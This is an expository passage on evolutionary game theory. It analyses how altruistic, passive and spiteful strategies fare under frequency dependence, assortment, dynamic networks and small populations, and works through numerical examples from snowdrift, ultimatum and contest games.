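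Measuring each type on its own would give the wrong prediction for the A, N, S game. Altruists earn 2 among themselves, passive types 0 and spiteful types −2.5, but in a mixture passive types beat spiteful types, and spiteful types beat altruists. Barker-Clarke, Gray and colleagues (2025) warn biologists about this kind of error in *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes*. They call it mirroring when mixing two cell types exactly reverses the advantage one has when each grows separately. They analysed payoffs from eight published experiments with microbes and cancer cells, and found that the outcome depended largely on the types' separate fitnesses in some experiments and on their interactions in others.

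### When the value of an act depends on how common it is

A mixture cannot last in the additive game because no type's advantage changes as it spreads. The simplest way to relax this is to let the payoff difference between A and N depend on the share of altruists, and the difference between S and N on the share of spiteful types:

f_A − f_N = u_A + s·x_A

f_S − f_N = u_S + t·x_S

Here u_A and u_S are the advantages of a rare altruist and a rare spiteful type over N, and the slopes s and t measure how those advantages change as each type spreads. Setting u_A = −c, u_S = −k and s = t = 0 recovers the additive game. The labels A and S now refer to helping and harming a partner, regardless of the effect on the actor.

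A slope can be positive because two individuals of the same type do well together. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* gives the example of cooperative hunters who catch larger prey as a pair. It also gives an example of a negative slope, in which spiteful individuals fight when they meet and both suffer extra harm.

The snowdrift game also has a negative slope. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it adds 1.7 to each driver's payoff, and the work subtracts 1.4 from the payoff of a driver who does it alone, or 0.7 from each if they share it. A driver therefore gains 0.3 by shovelling if the partner stays in the car but loses 0.7 by shovelling if the partner does too, so u_A = 0.3 and s = −1. For harming, suppose a raider gains 0.2 from a partner who does not raid and loses 0.8 against another raider, so that u_S = 0.2 and t = −1.

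At an interior equilibrium, both advantages must be zero, which gives

x_A = −u_A/s and x_S = −u_S/t.

The remainder is N, so the equilibrium exists if both shares are positive and add up to less than 1. The Jacobian there has

determinant = s·t·x_A·x_S·x_N

trace = s·x_A(1 − x_A) + t·x_S(1 − x_S).

By the test in the previous section, the mixture is stable if both slopes are negative, repels in every direction if both are positive, and is a saddle if their signs differ.

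For the snowdrift and raiding numbers, the equilibrium has 30 per cent A, 20 per cent S and 50 per cent N. The determinant is 0.03 and the trace is −0.37. Small disturbances die out at rates between 0.12 and 0.25, so even the slowest halves about every six units of time.

The population never cycles in this family of games. To see why, consider

V = u_A·x_A + s·x_A²/2 + u_S·x_S + t·x_S²/2.

V increases along any path at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs in the population, which is positive unless all the types present earn the same payoff. A population that leaves a state can therefore never return to it. If both slopes are negative, V has a single peak. An interior equilibrium then lies at that peak and attracts every population that starts with all three types.

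The tests for corners and edges from the previous section give all the conditions for the other rest points. The last column shows these conditions evaluated with the numbers above.

| Rest point | Stable if | With u_A = 0.3, u_S = 0.2, s = t = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| All N | u_A < 0 and u_S < 0 | unstable: A and S can both enter |
| All A | u_A + s is above both 0 and u_S | unstable: N and S can both enter |
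| All S | u_S + t is above both 0 and u_A | unstable: A and N can both enter |
| A and N, x_A = −u_A/s | u_A > 0, u_A + s < 0 and u_S < 0 | 30% A; S can enter |
| N and S, x_S = −u_S/t | u_S > 0, u_S + t < 0 and u_A < 0 | 20% S; A can enter |
| A and S, x_A = (u_S + t − u_A)/(s + t) | u_A > u_S + t, u_S > u_A + s, and both earn more than N would | 55% A; N can enter |

If both slopes are negative, a stable mixture of A and S excludes N exactly when −u_A/s and −u_S/t add up to more than 1. For example, if u_A rises to 0.7 and u_S to 0.6, the two ratios add up to 1.3. Passive types disappear, and the population settles at 55 per cent A and 45 per cent S, each earning 0.15 more than a passive type would.

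If both acts are disadvantageous when rare (u_A and u_S are both negative), no mixture is stable. The interior equilibrium then requires two positive slopes, which makes it a repeller. For example, with the original costs, c = 1 and k = 0.5, and with s = 4 and t = 2, each act is advantageous only once the type performing it exceeds 25 per cent of the population. All three corners are stable, and the starting shares determine which type takes over. Altruists take over if the shares start equal.

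When the slopes have opposite signs, a mixture and a single-type population can both be stable. Suppose helping still has u_A = 0.3 and s = −1, but harming is disadvantageous when rare and advantageous when common, with u_S = −0.2 and t = 1. The two stable outcomes are then a mixture of 30 per cent A and 70 per cent N, and a population of only S.

### A threshold for harm in bacteria

Some bacteria release toxins that kill competitors, and the cell releasing them often dies too. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution* describes experiments by Chao and Levin with toxin-producing *Escherichia coli*. In shaken broth, producers could invade a population of sensitive cells only if their starting share was at least about 0.1. On agar plates, where cells stay near their relatives, a share of 0.001 was enough.

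The broth result fits a negative u_S and a positive t. If the producers' advantage rises linearly with their frequency and crosses zero at 10 per cent, t is ten times the fitness a producer loses by making the toxin. t is positive because producers tolerate their own toxin, so it harms only others, and the harm grows as producers spread. *Spatial structure* notes that when producers are rare in a well-mixed environment, they lose fitness by making the toxin while non-producers share the benefits of the killing.

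However, the straight line is only an approximation. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* reports that in earlier experiments, producers of colicin, one such toxin, had reduced fitness at both low and high starting shares. In its own experiments, strains that made enough colicin could outcompete their opponents even when they started out rare. The threshold therefore depends on both how much toxin a strain makes and how common it is.

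### Sacrifice at a mixed equilibrium

In a large population with random meeting, an individual that switches strategy does not change what others do to it. The payoff difference between A and N is therefore the net effect of helping on the helper's own payoff, and the difference between S and N is the net effect of harming on the harmer's. All types present at a rest point earn the same payoff, so at the equilibrium with 30 per cent A and 20 per cent S, both differences are zero and neither helping nor harming is a net sacrifice.

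The same act falls into different categories on either side of the equilibrium. Helping is mutually beneficial when helpers make up less than 30 per cent of the population. Above 30 per cent it leaves the helper worse off and counts as altruism. Harming is selfish when less than 20 per cent of the population does it, and spiteful above that. A biologist who finds helpers and non-helpers coexisting in stable proportions should therefore not assume that helping leaves the helpers worse off overall. Helping has no such net effect if the population is well mixed and mutation and migration are negligible. When individuals do not meet at random, an act can leave the actor worse off while its type still earns the average payoff, because that type receives more help.

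Helping and harming affect how much everyone earns at the equilibrium, even though all types earn the same amount. Suppose each altruist gives its partner 3 and each spiteful type takes 2, as before, and the advantages over N are still those of the example. Everyone at the equilibrium then earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the harm rose from 2 to 10, the shares would stay the same, but everyone would earn −1.1.

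Effects on fitness may also not be enough to determine who acted. *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?*, by Halperin and Levy, gives the example of the drumming katydid, an insect that normally avoids water. When a parasitic hairworm infects it, the katydid jumps into a pond and drowns, and the worm emerges to reproduce. The katydid loses fitness and the worm gains it, just as when an altruist helps another organism. Biologists call this parasitism because they regard the worm as the actor, but Halperin and Levy doubt that there is a satisfactory general account of what makes one organism the actor. In the A, N, S game, the modeller has already decided who acts by treating b and c as effects of the altruist's act.

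### Growth rates outside the game

The replicator equation leaves out any difference in growth that does not come from the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, argue that this limits its use in biology far more than most researchers acknowledge. They start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to track how many individuals there are of each type. Each type has an intrinsic growth rate γ, which is how fast it grows when there are too few individuals to affect each other. Interactions then raise or lower that rate. If n is the total number of individuals, the share of type 1 in a population of two types changes at the rate

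dx₁/dt = n·x₁x₂ [(γ₁ − γ₂)/n + f₁ − f₂].

If the intrinsic growth rates are equal, the fraction disappears and the shares follow the replicator equation, apart from a change of speed. The fraction also becomes negligible if the population grows without limit. In a bounded population with unequal rates, predicting the shares requires tracking n as well.

The main example has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator's growth rate falls by 3 for each unit of cooperators and by 5 for each unit of defectors. A defector's growth rate rises by 1 for each unit of cooperators and falls by 4 for each unit of defectors. Defectors take over if the two types have equal intrinsic growth rates, but the types coexist if the defectors' intrinsic rate is 1 and the cooperators' is above 1.25.

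Defectors on their own stop growing at n = 1/4, where a rare cooperator grows at γ₁ − 5/4, so cooperators can invade if γ₁ > 5/4. If γ₁ = 2, defectors can also invade a population of cooperators, and the two types settle at 37.5 per cent cooperators. The advantage u_A could represent the difference in intrinsic growth if n were constant, but n depends on the mixture. The term (γ₁ − γ₂)/n is 4 in a population of defectors and 1.5 in a population of cooperators, because the cooperator population is larger.

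Tarnita and Traulsen conclude that calling the types cooperators and defectors is misleading in such a case, because the terms imply a dilemma where there is none. Their real example is yeast that makes invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sucrose into glucose. Making the enzyme takes resources, and 99 per cent of the glucose diffuses away to other cells. Researchers who saw producers as cooperators expected non-producers to displace them, but the two coexisted in the laboratory. The 1 per cent of the glucose that producers keep gives them a substantial growth advantage when they are rare and sucrose is the only food.

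However, coexistence alone does not show that the replicator equation fails for yeast. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden described the interaction in their yeast experiments as a snowdrift game, and the replicator equation also predicts coexistence for that game. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* derives the same stable share, −u_A/s. The two explanations make different predictions when the total number of cells changes but the proportions stay the same. In Tarnita and Traulsen's equation, the difference in intrinsic growth then matters more, relative to the interactions, in a sparse population than in a dense one, whereas a game with fixed payoffs favours the same type at any density.

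Tarnita and Traulsen would keep the replicator equation where it clearly applies or is as suitable as any alternative, such as for human social behaviour. For microbes, they recommend models that track resources and population sizes directly. Even the Lotka–Volterra equations alone would not have predicted the yeast result. Using them, the experimenters would have expected either coexistence or the loss of the producers, depending on how much faster producers grow.

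## Meeting one's own type more or less often than chance

When individuals meet at random in the additive game, the types' payoffs differ only by the cost of acting. This changes once an individual's type affects whom it meets. In the standard model of assortment, an individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population with probability 1 − r. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, write the payoff of type i as

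fᵢ = r aᵢᵢ + (1 − r) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

and use it in the replicator equation in place of the payoff from random meetings.

### Hamilton's rule for helping and harming

In the additive game, a random partner changes an individual's payoff by E = b·x_A − h·x_S on average. A partner of the individual's own type adds b for altruists and nothing for passive types, and takes h from spiteful types. The payoffs are therefore

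f_A = −c + rb + (1 − r)E

f_N = (1 − r)E

f_S = −k − rh + (1 − r)E.

The last term is the same for every type, so it cancels. Each type's remaining score is r times its effect on its partner, minus its own cost: rb − c for altruists, 0 for passive types and −rh − k for spiteful types. The type with the highest score takes over from any starting population that includes it. Altruists win if r is above c/b, spiteful types win if r is below −k/h, and passive types win if r is between those values.

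With b = 3, c = 1, h = 2 and k = 0.5, the limits are 1/3 and −1/4. The sizes of the benefit and the harm now matter. Raising the harm from 2 to 200 moves the lower limit from −1/4 to −1/400, so a very slight tendency to meet other types would be enough for spite.

Suppose r = 0.5 and the population is half altruists and half passive individuals. Altruists are then paired with an altruist 75 per cent of the time, and passive individuals 25 per cent of the time. An altruist earns 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 on average, and a passive individual earns 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The difference of 0.5 is the altruist's score, and it stays the same as the shares of the two types change.

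Biologists know the condition for altruism as Hamilton's rule. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, write it as −C + RB > 0, where C is the actor's loss of fitness, B the recipient's gain and R their relatedness. For a spiteful act C is positive and B is negative, so the inequality can hold only if R is negative. They measure the actor's genetic similarity to its victims, Q₁, against its similarity to those who benefit when the victims no longer compete with them, Q₂:

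R = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂).

If the actor shares a gene with its victims with probability 0.2 and with the beneficiaries with probability 0.5, R is −0.6. Selection then favours harm that makes the victims lose more than 1.67 times as much fitness as the actor loses. Genes are only one way to satisfy the condition, because the r in the model is a correlation between the strategies of individuals who meet.

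Assortment also changes games that are not additive. Iyer and Killingback show that it has the same effect as replacing each payoff aᵢⱼ with r aᵢᵢ + (1 − r)aᵢⱼ and letting individuals meet at random, so the earlier tests for corners, edges and the interior still apply. In the snowdrift game of the previous section, 30 per cent of drivers shovel when meetings are random. Assortment raises the share to 0.3 + r/(1 − r), which is 55 per cent at r = 0.2, and everyone shovels once r exceeds about 0.41.

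At the 55 per cent mixture, shovellers and non-shovellers both earn 0.748. But a shoveller meets another shoveller 64 per cent of the time, so it would gain 0.34 if it stopped shovelling while its partners carried on. Helping is therefore a net sacrifice at this stable mixture, which it is not under random meeting.

### Scaled relatedness

Assortment is one of several reasons why an actor's effect on its partner can matter in selection. Scaled relatedness, written ρ here, is a more general quantity. It is the weight of that effect in selection, relative to the weight of the actor's effect on itself. In the model above, ρ equals r. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2014) gives the condition for a costly act to spread as −C + ρB > 0. C and B are in units of game payoff, which determines how many offspring an individual produces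 before the offspring compete for places, and ρ includes the effects of that competition.

One of their examples is a population divided into groups of N adults, where each adult survives to the next season with probability s and each offspring leaves its group with probability m. In that case

ρ = 2s(1 − m) / (N[2 − m(1 − s)] + 2(1 − m)s).

With ten adults per group, half of them surviving and one offspring in ten leaving, ρ is about 0.044, so selection favours helping only if the partner gains almost 23 times what the helper loses. If no adults survive, ρ is zero however few offspring leave. Group members are still relatives, but the extra offspring that result from helping compete with other relatives for the same places, and this competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping a relative.

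*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (2024) extends the calculation to populations in which individuals live and compete at varying distances. Here ρ is the actor's relatedness to the recipient minus its relatedness to those who lose out when the recipient does well, weighted by how much they lose, with the difference divided by a similar correction for the actor's own success. It is negative when those who lose out are more closely related to the actor than the recipient is. Peña and colleagues list two sources of negative values, a tendency to meet other types and very strong local competition.

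Because ρ depends on the population's structure and not on the strategies, the limits c/b and −k/h also apply to the additive game, with ρ in place of r. Any mechanism that can be reduced to a value of ρ can therefore favour altruism, spite or neither, but not both.

### Why a constant negative r is impossible

The algebra above is the same for positive and negative r, but a negative r limits which populations the model can describe. An individual of type i meets its own type with probability r + (1 − r)xᵢ, where xᵢ is that type's share of the population. At r = −1/4, this expression is negative whenever the share is below 20 per cent, so it cannot be a probability. With three types, the model therefore makes sense only where each type has at least 20 per cent of the population. These populations form a triangle covering 16 per cent of the triangle of all possible populations. An all-spiteful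 population is a corner of the larger triangle and lies outside the smaller one, as do all the other corners and the edges, so we cannot use the model to tell whether it resists newcomers.

No change to the formula could keep r constant and negative everywhere. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) defines assortment as the probability that a member of type i meets type i, minus the probability that a member of another type does. When type i is absent from the population, nobody meets it, so the second probability is zero and assortment cannot be negative.

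Pairing imposes a further limit. In a population of 10 spiteful and 90 passive individuals, at most 10 of the 90 can have a spiteful partner at any one time. Izquierdo and colleagues consider the extreme case for two types, in which members of the rarer type always pair with members of the commoner one. A spiteful type then earns more than a passive type by

h·x_S/x_N − k

when spiteful types are the minority, and by h·x_N/x_S − k when they are the majority. With h = 2 and k = 0.5, this is positive only while spiteful types make up between 20 and 80 per cent of the population. Spite must pass 20 per cent before it can spread, and it then settles in a stable mixture at 80 per cent. Passive types can always invade an all-spiteful population of this kind, however strongly individuals avoid their own type.

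Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, avoid negative probabilities with a different scheme. With probability q, an individual meets someone of a different type, drawn in proportion to the shares of the other types. Otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The payoff is

fᵢ = (1 − q) Σⱼ xⱼ aᵢⱼ + q Σⱼ≠ᵢ [xⱼ/(1 − xᵢ)] aᵢⱼ.

The chance of meeting one's own type is (1 − q)xᵢ, which is never negative. If the population contains only spiteful and passive types, the spiteful type's payoff exceeds the passive type's by qh − k, so spite spreads when q exceeds k/h, the same threshold as in Hamilton's rule.

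This convenience causes problems at the corners. Residents spend at least a fraction q of their encounters with newcomers, however rare the newcomers are, so each rare newcomer must take part in an enormous number of encounters. Payoffs near a corner also depend on which newcomers have arrived. Suppose q = 0.3 and the population is almost entirely passive. If all the newcomers are spiteful, residents lose 0.6 on average and the newcomers lose 0.5, so spite spreads. If half of them are altruists, residents gain 0.15 and spiteful newcomers do 0.65 worse than residents. Spite can increase from the start only if altruists make up less than one in fifteen of the newcomers, even though both types together are a negligible part of the population. Altruists decline faster than spiteful types, so spite can eventually increase in the equation, but a real population might have lost it by then.

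### Fairness and spite in the ultimatum game

Forber and Smead used this scheme to study the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a resource and a responder accepts the division or rejects it. After a rejection, neither gets anything. In their simplified version the proposer either offers half or demands a larger share d. Each strategy specifies both an offer and a response:

- **UA** makes unfair offers and accepts anything.
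- **UR** makes unfair offers and rejects unfair offers.
- **FA** makes fair offers and accepts anything.
- **FR** makes fair offers and rejects unfair offers.

They call UR the spiteful strategy because it keeps its partner's payoff as low as it can, often at its own expense. FA resembles an altruist in that it gives away half and puts up with unfair offers from others. If each player acts once as proposer and once as responder, the payoffs for d = 0.9 are

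| | meets UA | meets UR | meets FA | meets FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UA** | 1 | 1 − d = 0.1 | d + 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.5 |
| **UR** | d = 0.9 | 0 | d + 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.5 |
| **FA** | 1.5 − d = 0.6 | 1.5 − d = 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| **FR** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When players meet at random, UA is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. UR never does better than UA and does worse whenever someone makes it an unfair offer, so selection eliminates it. Populations can also remain fair, because FA and FR earn the same when nobody makes unfair offers, and every mix of the two is a rest point. UA can invade such a mix once FA makes up more than five ninths of it. Below that share, FR rejects enough unfair offers to keep UA out, but random drift can eventually raise FA's share above the threshold. In 10,000 simulations from random starting populations, 71 per cent ended with UA alone and the rest with a mix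 of FA and FR.

Negative assortment threatens the UA population because a responder who rejects an unfair offer loses 0.1, while the proposer loses 0.9. A few UR newcomers earn 0.9 each. The UA residents earn 1 from each other but only 0.1 from the newcomers, whom they meet with probability q, so their average is 1 − 0.9q. UR spreads once q exceeds 1/9. For a demand of d, the threshold is (1 − d)/d, the responder's loss from a rejection divided by the proposer's. It rises quickly as offers become less extreme, to 1/4 for a demand of 0.8 and 2/3 for a demand of 0.6.

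UR does not then take over completely. Two UR players reject each other's offers and earn nothing, while an FA player still gets 0.6 from a UR partner. UR and FA earn the same when the share of UR is

0.4 × (1 + q) / (1 − q).

When only UR and FA are present, each gains when it is rarer than in their equilibrium mixture. FR cannot invade this mixture, and UA can invade only if q is below 1/14. As q rises to 3/7, the share of UR reaches 1 and FA disappears. The mixture is stable for q between 1/14 and 3/7, and between 1/14 and 1/9 the all-UA population is also stable. Even above 3/7, a population of UR alone is not stable, because FR, which makes fair offers and rejects unfair ones, can invade it. A responder who rejected a fair offer would lose as much as the proposer, so spite gains no relative advantage over FR.

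The simulations show how much the outcome depends on the starting population. In the table below, the first three results columns give the percentage of runs that ended in each state. The last two give the average percentage of fair offers across all runs, first without mutation and then with it.

| q | UA alone | FA and FR | UR and FA | Fair offers | Fair offers with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
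| 0 | 71.5 | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 70.8 | 29.2 | 0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 13.9 | 34.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 27.2 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 46.6 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 26.1 | 73.9 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 24.3 | 75.7 | 43.7 | 26.8 |

Fair offers become much more common when UA loses its stability, because most of the populations that would have ended at UA now end in a mixture of UR and FA. Fair offers then become rarer as q increases, because UR's share of the mixture grows from 50 per cent at q = 1/9 to 74 per cent at q = 0.3.

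An increase in fair offers does not make the population better off. At q = 0.2, the mixture is 60 per cent UR and 40 per cent FA. A UR player meets another UR player in 48 per cent of its encounters, and both earn nothing. Everyone earns 0.728 on average, compared with 1 in a population of UA alone, where each individual loses as responder what it gains as proposer.

Mutation removes the other source of fairness. Forber and Smead give one newborn in a thousand a random type, so a few players always make unfair offers. Rejecting those offers lowers FR's payoff, while FA accepts them, so FA gradually displaces FR until UA can invade. When q is low, every population then ends up close to UA alone. When q is 0.15 or more, every population ends near the mixture of UR and FA, so only spite maintains a substantial share of fair offers.

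These rejections may not count as punishment. In a mix of FA and FR, fair offers are the norm, and rejection makes breaking that norm unprofitable. Forber and Smead find no such norm among UR and FA, where unfair offers are common, and attribute the rejections there to the relative advantage they bring under negative assortment. They suggest that spite that evolved this way could later have become the basis for punishment.

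The threshold of 1/9 depends on how individuals meet other types. In the scheme that Izquierdo and colleagues prefer, an individual inspects n random candidates and picks one of a different type if there is one. It meets its own type only if all n candidates share its type, which happens with probability xᵢⁿ, where xᵢ is that type's share of the population. When UR is very rare, UA residents almost never find a partner of a different type and still earn about 1, against 0.9 for UR. UA is therefore stable against a few spiteful mutants for any n. But in a population of UA and UR, UR spreads once its share exceeds about 6 per cent if individuals inspect two candidates, or about 1.2 per cent if they inspect ten.

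### Why positive assortment does little here

Positive assortment helps altruists in the additive game because they earn more among themselves than the other types do. In the ultimatum game, however, UA, FA and FR all earn 1 against their own type, so meeting one's own type more often adds the same amount to all three payoffs. The only other effect on these types is to shrink the differences between their payoffs by the factor 1 − r, which slows the dynamics. UR earns nothing against itself, so assortment makes it disappear sooner, but selection would remove it even without assortment.

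The simulation results are consistent with this. As r rose from 0 to 0.3, the proportion of runs that ended with UA alone rose from 71.5 to 72.5 per cent, little more than the chance variation expected between two sets of 10,000 runs. Forber and Smead contrast this with the Nash demand game, in which both players name their shares at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Two greedy players always get nothing in that game, so positive assortment does promote equal division.

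### Spite in the ultimatum game without assortment

Individuals who meet at random can still treat their own type differently. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) gives each of the four strategies a prejudiced and an unprejudiced version. Prejudiced players raise their offers and lower their demands by e when they meet each other, and do the opposite with unprejudiced players. With a low offer of 0.1 and a high one of 0.5, spite was rare as long as e was below 0.2. Above that value, spite jumped to around half of the population when selection was strong and the population had 100 members.

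The jump occurs where two prejudiced spiteful players begin to reach agreements. Each offers the other 0.1 + e and demands only 0.5 − e, so the offer meets the demand once e reaches 0.2. From then on, these players make deals with each other while still refusing them with outsiders. Spite did not rise sharply when Patra and colleagues kept the hostility to outsiders but removed the favouritism. However, at high e nearly everyone was prejudiced, and above the threshold all offers between prejudiced players succeed. Many players therefore had a strategy classed as spiteful but seldom harmed anyone.

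*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models two players who bargain repeatedly over a changing resource. One player owns the resource and makes the offers. An agreement uses up some of the resource, while a rejection lets it recover. Fairness mostly prevails when the resource grows quickly. When it grows slowly, only a rejection can bring it back from the depleted state, and spiteful behaviour dominates in that state. The rejections restore the resource, and repeated bargaining over a plentiful resource then promotes fairness. A player who rejects an offer may later share in a larger amount, so some of these rejections could be selfish by Hamilton's lifetime accounting.

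### Networks that change with behaviour

Forber and Smead acknowledged in 2014 that assortment might differ between types or change with their shares. They later took part in a study that makes this a central objection to models with a fixed r. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, let individuals learn both whom to visit and how to behave. There are two strategies, Social and Spiteful, which correspond to N and S. An encounter is worth 1 to each player before any harm, and they set h + k = 1, which gives the payoffs

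| | meets Social | meets Spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | 1 | 1 − h = k |
| **Spiteful** | 1 − k = h | 0 |

In each round, every individual visits one other, chosen with probability proportional to the weight it gives them. The weights start equal. After each round, old weights fade by a small fraction, and the visitor adds its payoff to the weight of the individual it visited. Being visited does not change an individual's weights. Occasionally an individual compares itself with someone it often interacts with, and copies their strategy if they had a higher average payoff per encounter in the last round. Most simulations began with equal numbers of the two types and ran for a million rounds, and the results combine 200 runs for each setting.

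| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Population size | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Ratio of harm to cost, h/k | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Speed of learning whom to visit | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Fraction of old weights lost per round | 0.001, 0.01 |
| Chance of visiting someone at random | 0.01 |
| Imitation rate in the main runs | 0.01 |
| Chance of adopting a random strategy when imitating | 0.01 |

Every population ended up with one strategy. If the ratio of harm to cost was high enough, that strategy was Spiteful at every population size and over a range of imitation rates. Spite also spread reliably from a single individual, and slower learning about partners only delayed its spread. But when individuals forgot too slowly, at a rate of 0.001 per round, they kept visiting partners who had since turned spiteful, and spite did not become dominant even when learning was very fast.

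Everyone first learns to visit Social individuals, who give the highest payoff. Spiteful individuals then receive few visitors and seldom meet each other. Social individuals mostly visit one another, but they cannot turn away the Spiteful ones who come to them. Assortment is therefore positive for Social individuals and negative for Spiteful ones, and a single r cannot describe both. As more individuals copy the Spiteful strategy, there are fewer Social ones to target, and visits become more random again.

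A simplified version shows when a single Spiteful individual can spread. It visits one Social individual, has no visitors of its own and earns h. Its victim has three encounters on average, one with the Spiteful visitor and two with Social individuals, and earns (k + 2)/3. The victim will copy its attacker if h is larger, which gives the condition

3h − k > 2.

Since h and k add up to 1, harm must be more than three times the cost. The condition becomes easier to meet as spite spreads. When half of a population of 50 is Spiteful, the cost can be as high as about 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the first invader.

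Fulker and colleagues also calculate assortment during this invasion, meaning how much more often than chance individuals meet their own type. Averaged over the whole population, assortment is positive whenever there are more than three individuals, but with k = 0.1, Hamilton's rule would require it to be below −1/9. They conclude that the rule based on a single r does not generalise to networks of this kind.

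The result also depends on whom individuals imitate. With k = 0.1, the first Spiteful individual earns 0.9 per encounter and its victim 0.7, but every other Social individual earns 1. In a population of 50, the average is 0.992. Under the replicator equation, a type that earns less than the average declines, so the Spiteful type would die out. Spite spreads in the network because the victim compares itself with its attacker.

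Average payoffs also leave out how many encounters each individual has. The Spiteful individual earns 0.9 from one encounter, while its victim earns 2.1 from three. When Fulker and colleagues let individuals compare total payoffs instead, spite quickly died out and the population always became Social. The difference matters for animals whose number of offspring depends on their total payoff. In a version closer to biological reproduction, where successful strategies are more likely to leave copies, spite still took over in a considerable share of runs, but less often than under imitation.

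## Small populations

In a finite population, unlike an infinite one, r can be both constant and negative. This can happen even when individuals do not choose their partners, because an individual cannot meet itself.

### Everyone but oneself

Suppose each individual in a population of size M is equally likely to meet any of the other M − 1. If M_S individuals are spiteful, a passive individual can meet all M_S of them, but a spiteful one can meet only the other M_S − 1. The probability of having a spiteful partner is therefore 1/(M − 1) lower for a spiteful individual than for a passive one, whatever the value of M_S.

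With M_A altruists, the payoffs of the spiteful and passive types in the additive game are

f_S = −k + [b·M_A − h(M_S − 1)]/(M − 1)

f_N = [b·M_A − h·M_S]/(M − 1)

and the difference is

f_S − f_N = −k + h/(M − 1).

For altruists the same subtraction gives f_A − f_N = −c − b/(M − 1), because an altruist never receives its own help. Both results fit the scaled relatedness rule, with ρ = −1/(M − 1). Selection favours spite if M is below 1 + h/k, which is 5 for h = 2 and k = 0.5.

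| Population size | Spiteful minus passive | Altruist minus passive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.50 | −2.50 |
| 4 | +0.17 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.75 |
| 10 | −0.28 | −1.33 |
| 100 | −0.48 | −1.03 |
| infinite | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Raising the harm from 2 to 200 would lift the limit from 5 to 401 individuals.

Hamilton derived the same number from genetics. In Patel and colleagues' reconstruction, he measured relatedness against the whole population, including the actor. The actor is genetically identical to itself, so including it slightly raises the population's average similarity to the actor. If the actor's similarity to each other member is Q, this average is 1/M + Q(M − 1)/M. The actor's relatedness to any other member is then −1/(M − 1), whatever the value of Q.

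Hamilton still expected small populations to produce little spite in nature. He argued that a population small enough for such extensive harm would already be in danger, and that a strongly spiteful mutation would probably drive it extinct. Smead and Forber (2019), in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, quote his comparison of such selection to "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

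### The finite-population ESS

The usual ESS test assumes that a few mutants have almost no effect on what residents earn. In a population of M, however, each resident has the mutant as one of its M − 1 possible partners. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, generalised the ESS to include this effect. With aᵢⱼ again the payoff to i against j, a single mutant y earns a_yx against residents who play x, while each resident earns

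[(M − 2)a_xx + a_xy]/(M − 1).

At a finite-population equilibrium, no single mutant earns more than the residents. A separate stability condition covers larger numbers of mutants. In a finite population, a mutant can gain an advantage by reducing a_xy, the residents' payoff against it, as well as by raising its own payoff. Schaffer therefore called the behaviour of an ESS player "spiteful", and showed that it becomes more spiteful as the population shrinks.

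In the Hawk-Dove game, Schaffer found that the stable strategy plays Hawk more often in a smaller population. With the payoffs used at the start (2 and 1 for a Dove, 3 and 0 for a Hawk), the stable probability of playing Hawk is M/[2(M − 2)] for populations of four or more. This is 50 per cent in an infinite population, 51 per cent among 100 individuals, 62.5 per cent among ten and 100 per cent among four. In the population of ten, an individual that plays Hawk instead of Dove reduces its own average payoff by 0.25 and its partner's by 2.25. The partner's loss is nine times as large, and this ratio equals M − 1, the point at which spite breaks even. The extra fighting reduces the average payoff from 1.5 in an infinite population to about 1.22.

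The correction usually becomes negligible as the population grows, but Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, found exceptions when payoffs tie. In one example, residents and mutants both earn 2 against a resident, while against a mutant, residents earn 0 and mutants earn −1. The resident strategy is an ESS by the usual test because it does better against mutants than they do against each other. But a lone mutant always earns 2, while residents sometimes meet the mutant and so earn slightly less on average. Mutants do better than residents until there are three mutants, however large the population is.

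Even three surviving mutants in a population of a million can help a second kind of mutant. In Neill's example, two kinds of mutant can each survive in small numbers, and they earn 1,000 when they meet each other. If a few of the first kind are present when the second arrives, the two together can replace the residents. Neill's test for large populations therefore also requires that, when there is a tie, residents earn more from mutants than mutants earn from residents.

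### A contest for a prize

Contests show how much damage this kind of selection can do. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 100. Each spends some effort, which it loses whatever the result, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A player who spends x against a rival who spends y therefore earns, on average,

100x/(x + y) − x.

At the Nash equilibrium, both players spend 25 on effort and earn 25 net of that effort. If these two players are the whole population, however, selection favours whichever earns more. A player who raises its effort from 25 to 50 wins two thirds of the time, but its payoff falls from 25 to 16.7. Its rival's payoff falls further, to 8.3, so selection favours the more aggressive player.

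The stable effort maximises the difference between the two payoffs,

100(x − y)/(x + y) − (x − y).

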